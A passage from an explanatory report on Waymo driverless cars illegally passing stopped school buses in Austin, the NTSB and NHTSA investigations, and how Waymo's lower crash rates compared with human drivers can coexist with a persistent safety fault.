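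That explanation does not cover later incidents. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January. The five additional incidents occurred over about eight weeks, a lower rate than before, but those weeks included school holidays. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported another incident on 25 March.

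NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car's software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four before the Waymo car and one after.

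NTSB's preliminary account establishes that the car had stopped and then drove on after receiving a wrong answer. It doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", why the software needed the agent's input, or whether the car would have stayed still without an answer. NTSB has not determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents, so remote staff may not have been involved in all of them.

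A correct answer from the remote agent would presumably have kept the car still, and a detector that could recognise the bus's signals without help might have done the same. Testing only the detector and planner would miss this kind of failure, so the test has to include the remote agent, with the same images, time pressure and workload as in service.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the fault. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had updated every affected car. NHTSA is also assessing what caused these later incidents, which could be the original fault, a different fault with the same result, or errors by remote staff.

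Most incidents came after the fix, but the period after it was much longer, so the fix may still have reduced the rate. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the release's broad deployment and the end of the update, and 30 in the following 36 school weeks. Then 60% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA treats the real totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Even a lower rate may not be enough, because a recall is supposed to remove a defect.

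Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, and the first incident that Waymo linked to the fault led to no citation. Schools also close for the summer, leaving fewer weeks in which a violation could occur.

### Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers'

While these investigations continued, evidence accumulated that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*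 (2026).

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The 95% confidence intervals are based on those counts and use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events. They assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
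|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison, which have attracted most of the criticism. One concern is that Waymo analysed its own record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, carried out an independent study. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

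The reduction varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small. Companies don't have to report how far they drive, so even this study relied on Waymo for its mileage figures. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

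Another criticism is that people do not report all their crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. The correction comes from national data and may not fit every city, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

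Driving conditions may also differ. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. It does not adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that drives more at night than people do would look worse than it should, and vice versa.

Critics also object to comparing Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. Waymo replies that this comparison measures the effect of its service on current traffic. The company has no mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses the objection. In that study, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models with modern driver assistance,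 according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average American death rate, driving as far as Waymo's vehicles have would result in about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. A sharp fall in serious injuries and deaths combined might not show how much deaths alone had fallen.

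The crash rates are also averages over many software versions, and the August 2025 release that led to the school-bus recall contributed only a small part of the 271.3 million miles.

### How a low crash rate and a persistent fault can both be true

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study counts only collisions. Even if a car repeatedly passes school buses illegally, its crash rate doesn't rise unless it hits someone.

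Even if some violations injured children, the crash rate might not show it. Suppose one in 1,000 illegal passes injures a child. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week over a 36-week school year, that would be about one injury every 18 years. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so one more would not visibly change the rate. The fault would still expose children to a danger that the law specifically forbids and that Waymo could prevent.

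When an Austin television station asked about the violations, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Koopman, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). That figure doesn't measure how the cars perform around school buses. To measure that, a tester needs to know how often the cars encounter a stopped bus. Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 10% if the cars had 15 encounters a week, but 0.1% if they had 1,500. Comparing the cars' rate with that of human drivers would show which is safer near a school bus. In one incident, on 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

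Pickford, speaking for the school district's police in The Texas Tribune (2026), said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's cars run the same software, so all of them can repeat a mistake until the company corrects it. A successful correction then reaches every car.

A safety case needs separate claims for the overall crash rate and for specific dangerous behaviour, because success on one does not make up for failure on the other. It also needs a rule for what to do when new evidence contradicts a claim. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop.

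In a later case, Waymo did restrict its cars, limiting motorway driving in 2026 while it looked for the causes of problems in construction zones, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). It began installing a software update on 16 June and started to resume motorway driving on 25 June. Before release, a developer could set a similar rule for school buses. For example, after a given number of violations, cars would stay away from bus routes at school times until the corrected software had passed held-out tests.
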